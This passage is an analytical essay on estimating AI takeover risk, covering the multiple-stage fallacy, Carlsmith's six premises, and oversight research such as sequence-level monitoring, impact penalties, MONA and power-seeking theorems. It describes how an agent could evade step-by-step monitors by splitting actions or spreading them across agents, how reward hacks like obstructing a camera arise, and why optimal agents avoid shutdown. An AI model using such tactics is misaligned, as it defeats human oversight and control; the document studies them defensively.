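In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage, which comes to about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining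 two, while prediction markets put the chance at about 75 per cent.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the AI Alignment Forum, grants that Silver's low forecast may have been reasonable in advance, since Trump's success surprised many people. It suggests that Silver's more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have no better than an even chance at the fifth.

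Silver didn't adjust his probabilities for the later steps to assume that the earlier ones had succeeded, which is one source of the fallacy. Even people who know the rule find this mistake hard to avoid, because imagining a surprise seems to change their minds less than seeing it happen. The other source is treating optional steps as required. If there are two ways to get past an obstacle, failing at one doesn't end the chain.

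Yudkowsky adds that people tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they usually arrive at a lower estimate when they list more stages. The markets' figure for Trump implied chances of about 90 per cent at one of the last two stages and 80 per cent at the other. Without the markets, anyone who gave those numbers would have sounded overconfident.

Yudkowsky, who says he has never used this style of reasoning, goes too far in saying that nobody else should. Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), written after Yudkowsky called his forecast about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replies that he made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well and could see only one serious route to revival. He admits that it is hard to imagine those earlier successes fully, and that an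 early version of his model had too many categories of "other" failure.

Kaufman argues that listing the steps makes people think about what could go wrong, so they are less likely to be too optimistic about a plan. Businesses routinely use the method to estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers, and he says it works much better than guessing the total. A commenter on Kaufman's Facebook page recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time.

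These are good reasons to keep multiplying, but the business example makes the method look more reliable than it is for an AI takeover. A shop can base its conditional probabilities on thousands of real cases by counting how many of the people who fill a basket go on to pay, whereas nobody has such data on AI systems that completed the first five steps of a takeover.

### Several ways to take each step

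If a step has k independent routes, each with a chance p of working, then:

P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If any of five independent routes can complete a step, and each has a 0.3 chance of working, the step has a 0.83 chance of success. A chain of ten such steps would succeed about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about six times in a million if each step had only one route.

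Even so, 16 per cent is far from a near certainty. Each step would need eight such routes to give the ten-step chain a better than even chance of succeeding. Alternative routes are therefore a good reason to doubt that a takeover is practically impossible, but they don't show that one is likely unless there are many of them or some are very likely to work.

The routes also have to be independent. If all five depended on the same thing, such as nobody checking who was paying for some servers, a single precaution could block them all, and the step's chance might be little higher than 0.3. Dependence between the steps of a chain usually makes the chain more likely to succeed, but dependence between alternative routes reduces the benefit of having several. Assuming dependent steps and independent routes therefore usually gives the highest estimate of the risk, and the reverse assumptions give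 the lowest.

A long list of alternatives can mislead in the same way as a long list of stages. If each of twenty independent routes has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. If the true figure for each were 2 per cent, that chance would be 33 per cent. Few people can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance for an event that has never happened.

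AI systems may also attempt the whole chain several times. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, twenty independent attempts would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. But people would probably learn from any failures they noticed, so later attempts might well face stronger defences.

### A poll on ten steps

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz ran a series of Twitter polls to find out which steps in an AI takeover people doubted. He asked them to imagine a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet. It was smarter and much faster than people and could copy itself, but it could not improve its own design or invent fundamentally new technology. He gave it a deliberately simple ten-step plan that began with gaining money and helpers and ended with everyone dead. For each step, respondents said how likely it was to work if the earlier steps had worked.

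When asked about the plan as a whole, 34.1 per cent of respondents thought the AI was favoured to succeed and 49.1 per cent thought it was not. The step they doubted most often was stopping rival superintelligences from existing, which 48.6 per cent expected to fail and 43.7 per cent expected to work. Mowshowitz thought they were right to doubt this step most, because any rivals would be opponents of similar strength, and without them the AI could take as long as it liked.

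Anyone who thinks the whole plan will probably work should also think that each step will probably work. If two-thirds of respondents had accepted each of the ten steps, and their doubts about different steps had been independent, fewer than 2 per cent would have accepted all ten. About a third expected the plan to succeed, so the doubts must have been concentrated in the same people. Mowshowitz inferred that roughly the same 30 per cent rejected each of the last five steps, though he could not match one person's answers across poll questions.

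That pattern suggests that many respondents had a general opinion about how much an AI could achieve through intelligence and applied it to every question. It also suggests that some never accepted the premises. About a third still expected humanity to survive an AI that wanted everyone dead, even after being told to assume that it controlled the world and had automated its infrastructure. Mowshowitz concluded that a poll like this can't elicit real conditional probabilities.

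The poll is useful for finding where people disagree, but it can't show who is right, because the respondents were a self-selected group giving opinions about a system that nobody has seen. The clustering of their answers also doesn't show that the steps would succeed or fail together in reality, since a person can be consistently optimistic or pessimistic about ten unrelated things.

### Carlsmith's six premises

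*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to put numbers on the argument. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, a certain kind of AI system would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and they make plans and understand how power would help them.

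The table shows Carlsmith's probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, next to two later sets of estimates. One is from Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and the other is from a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) who reviewed the premises in 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
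|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
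| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Only the fourth and fifth premises are about what the AI systems would do. Carlsmith's figures for those two give a 26 per cent chance that systems of the dangerous kind would go on to disempower humanity. He did not break this estimate down into separate actions, so it doesn't depend on any particular route.

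Carlsmith told readers to put very little weight on the numbers. The total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent between his low and high inputs, and his own central estimate varied from 1 to 10 per cent depending on his mood. He called the total a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

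Soares suspected that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent came from the method of splitting the argument into steps. If people try to look reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps about 50 per cent, the combined probability will be about 1 in 2^n whatever the subject. That is about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them. Carlsmith had anticipated this objection and added a three-premise version, which also gave about 5 per cent. This was a weak check, as he acknowledged, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

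Soares also tried both versions. His three-premise answer was 77 per cent, and his six-premise answer was 69 per cent. He blamed the difference on the fallacy and thought that even 77 per cent was too low. The eight-point difference is worth correcting, but it is much smaller than the gap between his 69 per cent and Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Most of that gap comes from the third and fifth premises, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain a disaster once it had begun. Using Soares's figures for those two premises alone in Carlsmith's calculation raises the total from 5 to 27 per cent. Most of their disagreement is therefore about AI and society, and a better way of combining the probabilities would not remove it.

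The superforecasters' answers also point to a problem with the method. Their median figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2 per cent, but their overall estimate was 1 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. Some of them may also not have fully assumed that the earlier premises were true when they judged the later ones.

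Soares also complained that Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into steps but not the path to survival. He gave an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. If these conditions have moderate probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. Soares therefore made the mistake he had warned about, treating helpful conditions as required ones. His example still shows how much the answer can depend on which outcome a forecaster breaks into steps.

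Carlsmith's main defence was that some claims do have many parts. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them deserves a very low probability, even if one distrusts multiplying probabilities. A good list of premises should separate things that vary independently and make clear any cause that links them. He thought that the difficulty of the technical problem and the quality of society's response were mostly unrelated, which supports giving them separate premises. But he was considering the kind of update the rule requires, a higher probability for the fifth premise, because a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI might be much closer to losing control altogether.

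In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky dismissed the 5 per cent as a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate" and misdescribed one of its premises. He said it gave only an 80 per cent chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI", but the 80 per cent was for strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system. Still, the first two premises look far more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Someone who took both as true would get about 10 per cent from Carlsmith's other four figures, though the events of the past five years might be a reason to change those too.

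### One scenario and the class it belongs to

A single scenario can never be more probable than the class of scenarios it belongs to, and it is nearly always much less probable. Someone could consistently give the exact events of the Sable story less than one chance in a million and think that an AI takeover was likely. Suppose there were 1,000 distinct takeover stories, no two of which could both happen, and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance. There would then be a 50 per cent chance that one of them happened. With only ten such stories, the chance would be 0.5 per cent. The improbability of one story doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but they still need a reason to think that the class is large or that some of its members are fairly likely.

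Forecasters also disagree widely when they skip the steps and estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe directly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Carlsmith's figures are guesses too, but because he gave one for each premise, Soares could identify the two premises that mattered most and argue about those.

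## Why checking each step alone can miss a harmful sequence

Whether a chain succeeds also depends on how people inspect it. They can judge each action alone (step-by-step inspection) or judge a whole series of actions together, including running totals (sequence-level inspection). If no single step has to look alarming, as premise 4 claims, people using step-by-step inspection could approve every action that leads to a takeover.

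### Harm that belongs to the sequence

A sequence of actions can be harmful even when each action is harmless on its own. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, give the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company. Each step is common office work, but together the steps leak confidential information. They call it "safety drift" when every action passes a check in its immediate context but the series as a whole breaks a safety rule.

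The clearest cases involve a quantity that adds up. If inspectors approve any action that adds no more than e to a total, then n approved actions can produce:

largest total = n × e

Suppose a company lets an agent rent up to 10 servers per request without approval. A hundred requests could give it 1,000 servers without breaking the rule. If the limit were one server per request, the agent would just need ten times as many requests. Limiting the total works better. If the agent may rent only 50 servers altogether, its sixth request for 10 servers breaks the rule, however ordinary that request looks.

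Someone also has to decide when to reset the total to zero. Without resets, a monitor will eventually flag any busy agent, but with daily resets it can miss growth that takes a year. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that records the most sensitive data an agent has read and the most powerful kind of tool it has used. Neither record ever goes down, so their model implies that every agent left unsupervised for long enough will reach a violation.

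The test of the monitor used 72 runs of an agent doing simulated office and computing tasks, 38 of which ended in a violation. A language model that judged each action alone caught 52.6 per cent of the violating runs and raised false alarms on 38.2 per cent of the safe ones. Showing it the three most recent actions as well raised detection only to 57.9 per cent and increased false alarms to 47.1 per cent. The monitor caught 94.7 per cent of the violating runs and raised false alarms on 11.8 per cent of the safe ones.

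Two advantages the monitor had make this result weaker evidence for sequence-level inspection than it appears. The monitor used much the same rules that Dhodapkar and Pishori had used to decide which runs counted as violations. It also had access to the type of task the agent was doing, which was nearly enough by itself to predict violations. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without checking any actions, would have caught 97 per cent of the violations and raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the safe runs. Checking each step alone can still miss a harmful sequence, whatever this test shows, but we shouldn't expect a running record to catch 95 per cent of violations elsewhere.

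### What running totals cannot count

Running totals work only for things people can count, such as servers, money and copies of a program. Influence is much harder to measure. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins officials' trust partly by giving good advice, and nobody could say how much trust each piece of advice added.

Researchers have proposed very different measures of influence. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses "empowerment", a quantity from information theory for how much an agent can affect the state of its surroundings. Measures of this kind count the outcomes an agent can bring about but don't weight them by importance. An agent that can rearrange thousands of icons on a screen could therefore score higher than one that can only switch a power station on or off.

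*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead grades an agent's causal impact from 0 to 1 and calls any grade of 0.67 or above "comprehensive". This scale could reflect the power station's importance, but the grades rest on descriptions such as "substantial and enduring change", so two careful inspectors might grade the same agent differently.

Inspectors can count proxies for an agent's influence, such as how many systems it can alter or how many decisions it makes without approval. These are worth counting, but an agent could stay within a limit on each one and still become the adviser everybody follows. Inspecting whole sequences of steps is therefore more useful for detecting AI systems that accumulate money and machines than for detecting a slow transfer of trust to them.

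### Context and false alarms

The same action can be right in one context and wrong in another. An agent that rents 20 servers may be doing what its employer asked, or it may be gathering machines for its own purposes, and the rental request looks the same either way.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that permissions don't solve this problem. An agent that is allowed to read a database and send email can leak the database. The company could withdraw one of the permissions, but then the agent couldn't do much of its legitimate work. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a method for judging agents' actions, therefore tells the judge that sensitive tools are not automatically unsafe. The judge should mark an action as unsafe if, for example, it goes beyond what the user authorised or "materially advances a harmful workflow". But a judge can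 apply that last test only if it already has some idea what the workflow is.

Kaptein and colleagues propose that software outside the agent should estimate the risk before each step:

chance of a violation = f(agent, steps so far, proposed next step, state of the organisation)

The software would still approve or block one step at a time, but it would consider all the earlier steps. The paper proposing this reports no experiments, and the difficult part is finding a good f. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) instead builds the history into the agent. Before each action, its defence compresses the series so far into a short internal representation, which steers the model to stop once a harmful aim becomes apparent. Both approaches need the history to contain enough evidence before the harm occurs, which it may not if every step until the last has a good explanation.

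Harmful actions are also rare, which makes them hard to find among the false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, and a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Inspectors would receive about 10,000 false alarms a day. If ten of the actions were harmful and the check caught nine of them, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. Spending five minutes on each alarm would take more than a hundred full-time inspectors. The company could make the check less sensitive to reduce the false alarms, but the check would then probably miss more of the harmful actions.

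Judging whole tasks can reduce the number of alarms. If the million actions belong to 10,000 tasks of 100 actions each, a check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless tasks raises about 100 false alarms a day. A check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of individual actions would flag about 63 per cent of harmless tasks at least once, if its errors were independent. This reduction depends on the check being as accurate for a whole task as for a single action, and long tasks are harder to judge.

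The same arithmetic applies when people must approve each action, and Kaptein and colleagues add that the steps before a request may already contain the violation. They would use human approval selectively and have software decide when to ask and what history to show the reviewer.

### Work split among several agents

When several agents share a task, each agent's record can look harmless on its own. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a financial company with an advisory agent, a trading agent, and a rule against combining certain information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The trading agent's reply may combine that information, even though both agents have acted within their permissions.

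*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves, more generally, that two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal separately may be able to reach it together, if the goal requires a combination of abilities that neither has alone. Similarly, if a vault needs two keys, an inspector who tested each keyholder separately would correctly report that neither could open it. The paper's counterexample is deliberately simple, but it shows that a company can't conclude that a group of agents is safe by certifying them one at a time.

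Running totals need to cover groups of agents. If 50 agents may each rent 20 servers, they can rent 1,000 between them while every agent stays within its limit. To add up their orders, someone has to know the agents are working together and have access to all their records. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but it is much harder when the agents work for different companies, which have little reason to share their records and may have legal reasons not to.

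### The law on splitting bank deposits

People split transactions to stay under limits too, and American law has dealt with the problem for decades. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, under rules dating from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Someone trying to avoid a report could deposit $9,000 at a time, and a clerk who checked each deposit alone would find nothing to report.

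One remedy is to add the deposits together. If a bank knows that the same person made several cash deposits in one day, or that several people made them on one person's behalf, it must treat them as a single transaction, so two deposits of $6,000 trigger a report. But a person who deposits $9,000 a day for ten days stays below the daily limit. In 1986 Congress made it a crime, known as "structuring", to split transactions in order to avoid a report. This applies even if the transactions are spread over many days or several banks, and even if the money was honestly earned.

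A company could add up purchases across its AI agents and across days, and also forbid agents to split up a request that would otherwise need approval. The second rule would cover cases that the first missed, because it has no daily limit for agents to stay under.

The law's history also shows that a ban on a pattern can penalize people who may have done nothing else wrong. Whether split deposits count as structuring depends on why someone split them, which a bank statement doesn't show. A shopkeeper may have ordinary reasons for depositing $9,000 at a time. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authority had seized money over suspected structuring. In about nine out of ten, the inspector general found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source. Someone who found an AI agent making many small purchases would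 have the same difficulty working out why.

Banks have some advantages over people who inspect AI agents. A bank can add up dollar amounts and usually knows who owns an account, but much of what an agent gains may have no price, and the agent may run as hundreds of copies under different user names.

### Whether a longer chain is easier to discover

A long chain gives people more chances to notice it, which is a serious argument against premise 4. The chance of discovery follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of several independent routes works. If inspectors have an independent 2 per cent chance of catching the system at each step, they discover a 100-step chain 87 per cent of the time. With 35 steps, discovery is already more likely than not. Splitting a plan into small steps therefore does not always make it harder to detect. Suppose inspectors would notice one large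 purchase half the time. Replacing it with 100 small purchases would reduce the chance of discovery only if they noticed each small one less than about 0.7 per cent of the time.

But the chances of discovering each step are unlikely to be independent. If all the inspectors rely on the same faulty assumption, those who miss the first step may miss the others for the same reason, and the chance of discovery can stay near 2 per cent however long the chain becomes.

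Most cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose there is an even chance that the inspectors have a blind spot that hides the whole chain, and that otherwise they catch each step 4 per cent of the time. Their average chance of catching any one step is still 2 per cent, but their chance of discovering a 100-step chain is 49 per cent, and extra steps could never raise it above 50 per cent.

Adding a different kind of inspector can therefore help much more than adding another of the same kind. Copies of one AI model are likely to miss the same problems, and in July 2026 none of the many OpenAI agents that could have alerted people did so. Human reviewers from outside a company may notice what its own staff overlook. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that such reviewers raised new concerns that materially affected the scope of the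 company's argument and its use in decisions.

Finding one step also has to lead someone to look at the others. An inspector who assumes an odd purchase is a mistake and cancels it has stopped that step without discovering the sequence it belongs to.

### Penalties for having too much impact

Instead of relying on inspectors, developers could train agents to avoid large effects that their tasks don't require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied an early version of this idea at DeepMind. They subtract a penalty from the reward that the agent receives for its task:

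total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world is from a baseline, and β sets the penalty for each unit of distance. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any lasting change, whoever causes it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.

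The baseline could instead be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent then no longer has a reason to interfere with the customer's lunch, but it may undo its own good work. In another simulation, it earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. It then puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline, in which the vase breaks.

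Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by using a stepwise baseline, which asks what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) observe in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this baseline takes the results of all earlier actions as given. An agent that adds one server a day is 100 servers away from the do-nothing baseline after 100 days, but only ever one server away from the stepwise baseline. As long as each server's benefit to the agent's task exceeds the penalty for one server, the agent has no reason to stop. The stepwise baseline has the same weakness as step-by-step inspection. Krakovna and colleagues do simulate the later effects of the latest action, which helps with delayed harm but doesn't add up the effects of earlier actions.

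The choice of distance measure also matters. Krakovna and colleagues' "relative reachability" penalises an agent for reducing the number of states it could still reach, so an agent that gained 1,000 servers without closing off any options would receive no penalty. They compare it with "attainable utility", which measures how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals and, in its standard form, penalises gains in that ability as well as losses. This is closer to a penalty on power, and it gives an agent some reason not to collect resources that would help with almost any goal.

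Lindner and colleagues describe several problems that these designs left unsolved. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a motorway, because the car would crash. A penalty on the weight of waste from a chemical plant could favour a small amount of poison over a large amount of oxygen. Choosing β is also difficult, because a designer who starts with a high penalty and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

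Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the last problem by adjusting the penalty while the agent works. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models or simple checks, score each action the agent is considering. They also score a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the default's, and the system chooses the action with the highest usefulness after subtracting λ times that penalty. After each action, it updates λ:

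new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a clear violation and 0 for a safe action, α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η controls how quickly λ changes. If α is 5 per cent and η is 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and each safe action lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 safe actions to cancel one violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under mild conditions, the long-run rate of violations stays at or below the target α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. The method also reduced unethical choices in text-based games. In both cases, the rate of violations closely matched the target.

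However, the method depends on someone recognising violations soon after they happen. If every step in a sequence looks harmless, λ falls after each one, so the agent gets more freedom as the sequence goes on. A low average rate of violations is also not enough if a single violation could be irreversible.

### Rewarding only steps that an overseer would endorse

Another proposal aims to stop training from teaching an agent plans that people don't understand. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent by rewarding it for good results, but the agent may find a way to earn the reward without doing what they wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

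*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, focuses on reward hacks that take more than one step. In these hacks, at least two steps are needed to get the high reward, and none is enough on its own. An overseer might therefore check each step and find nothing wrong.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an agent to choose steps that lead to high rewards later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards it differently:

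ordinary training: value of a step = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: value of a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what follows. An agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. Training doesn't reward the agent for preparing a trick that the overseer didn't foresee.

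Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its programs scored well on those tests and badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

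In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to accept them, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty, but its decisions still depended on nationality. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

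The third experiment used a much simpler agent, which had to push one block into a hole on a grid in view of a camera. The agent could score with two blocks instead of one by obstructing the camera's view. It learned to do this when training optimized reward over many steps, but not when it was trained with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) later reproduced this difference.

In a further test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and the reward hacking returned. An overseer who waits for good results before approving a step gives the agent a reason to produce those results by any means that works.

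MONA can also keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer would not approve. When the program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made a famous move that experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose mistakes might be too dangerous or too well hidden to correct afterwards.

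MONA also does not prevent harm that takes only one step, so designers must make each step too small to do unacceptable damage. It removes only one source of bad plans, since an agent might still act on aims it acquired elsewhere in its training.

A more basic limit is that MONA doesn't assess the combined effect of the steps. An overseer who approves each purchase because it looks useful could still approve a thousand of them. MONA is therefore a better defence against an agent with a hidden plan than against the scenario in the hand-over view, where people understand and want each step.

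### A theorem about honest predictors

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging risk with a component designed to have no goals. This component, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the software withholds the answer.

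A Predictor could wrongly classify many answers as safe when together they steer people towards harm. One of the paper's examples of such harm is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in one actor. Each answer might seem plausible, so someone checking them separately could miss the pattern.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

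chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a harmful plan requires many errors in the same direction. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They expect C to be small because training does not reward causing harm, and so does not directly favour the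 dangerous Predictors.

Bengio and colleagues stress that the chatbot figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because one mistaken belief about mental health might cause all 10,000 errors. If 1 per cent of Predictors held that belief, R would be at least 1 per cent, and the theorem would offer little reassurance. The theorem is sound given its assumptions, but how much safety it provides depends on R and C, which we don't know and can't directly calculate in practice.

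Even an ideal Predictor could allow harm to build up. The paper measures increases in risk by log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the software withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by 0.02 or more. If each answer raises them by 0.01, every answer passes. But if the effects added up, 1,000 answers would raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2 per cent.

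Bengio and colleagues treat safety over the whole series as a separate condition, which designers must check or assume. They suggest a risk budget, in which the software would keep a running total of risk and stop releasing answers before the total became too high. To set one, designers would need to know how the effects of separate answers combine, because two answers might do far more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, as with the two keys to the vault.

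The guarantee covers only harms that arise from a single Predictor's own misalignment, not those from agents that use the Predictor, deliberate misuse or several Predictors working together. Designers would also have to specify the harm in advance. They could fairly easily set a limit on one actor's share of the world's computing power, but a limit on its political influence would need a measure that researchers haven't yet agreed on.

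## Whether a capable system would seek resources at all

Premise 1 holds that capable systems would have a reason to gather resources, because more resources would serve almost any aim. If they had no such reason, inspectors would have much less to worry about. Bostrom argued for the premise informally. A group of computer scientists has since proved a theorem that seems to support it, and several philosophers have asked how much the theorem and similar arguments establish.

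### A choice between two doors

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads only to outcome A. The second leads to a room where it can choose between B, C and D. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might think each of the four outcomes equally likely to be its favourite. The second door is then the better choice for three goals out of four. Most of the outcomes the agent might want are behind that door, so it can prefer the door without valuing choice for its own sake.

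Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this result. Their model of the world has a fixed number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a score and so plays the part of a goal. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

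power = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals of (best total reward from this state − reward for this state now)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count for the agent. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent stays forever in the outcome it picks. Its power is then 1/2 behind the first door, the average of one random number, and 3/4 behind the second, the average of the highest of three.

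The theorem holds even if some outcomes are more likely than others to be the favourite. It starts with any reward function and reassigns its scores to the states in every possible order. If one option contains a copy of everything another offers, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the larger option as favour the smaller. If the four outcomes score 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 possible orders, and a patient agent should take the second door in 18 of them.

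Being switched off is much like outcome A, because the agent can never leave that state. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for most reward functions, a patient agent that acts optimally would avoid being shut down. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, most ways of scoring the game would give the player a reason to avoid the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the real scoring. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, so their theorem doesn't establish premise 1.

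### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes agents that act optimally in a world they fully understand. Trained systems rarely act optimally, and they usually see only part of their surroundings. This matters because an option is worth nothing to an agent that can't find it. Somebody could buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win, because they don't know which ticket to buy. Likewise, if the agent in the room doesn't know how to reach C or D, the second door is no better than the first.

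Whether an agent seeks power also depends on its patience. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares outcome A with the room itself and ignores what lies beyond, so with random rewards it is equally likely to choose either door. Even for an optimal, patient agent, gaining power is not always the best way to reach its goal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the option with more power is the best choice for only a third of goals.

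The most doubtful assumption in counting shuffled goals is that they are all equally likely, since developers don't choose goals by shuffling. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* borrows an analogy from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car won't work. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage power-seeking. They also say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

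### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a case for catastrophe needs much more than the usefulness of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
2. Many agents would pursue it.
3. Many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, most people pursue some money and power, but hardly any try to rule the world.

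He makes three objections to using the theorem to support the third claim. One is that the theorem addresses a different question, whether an agent would resist shutdown, which matters most if the agent is already trying to disempower people. An agent could also want power, as Turner and colleagues define it, in order to help humanity or save the whales.

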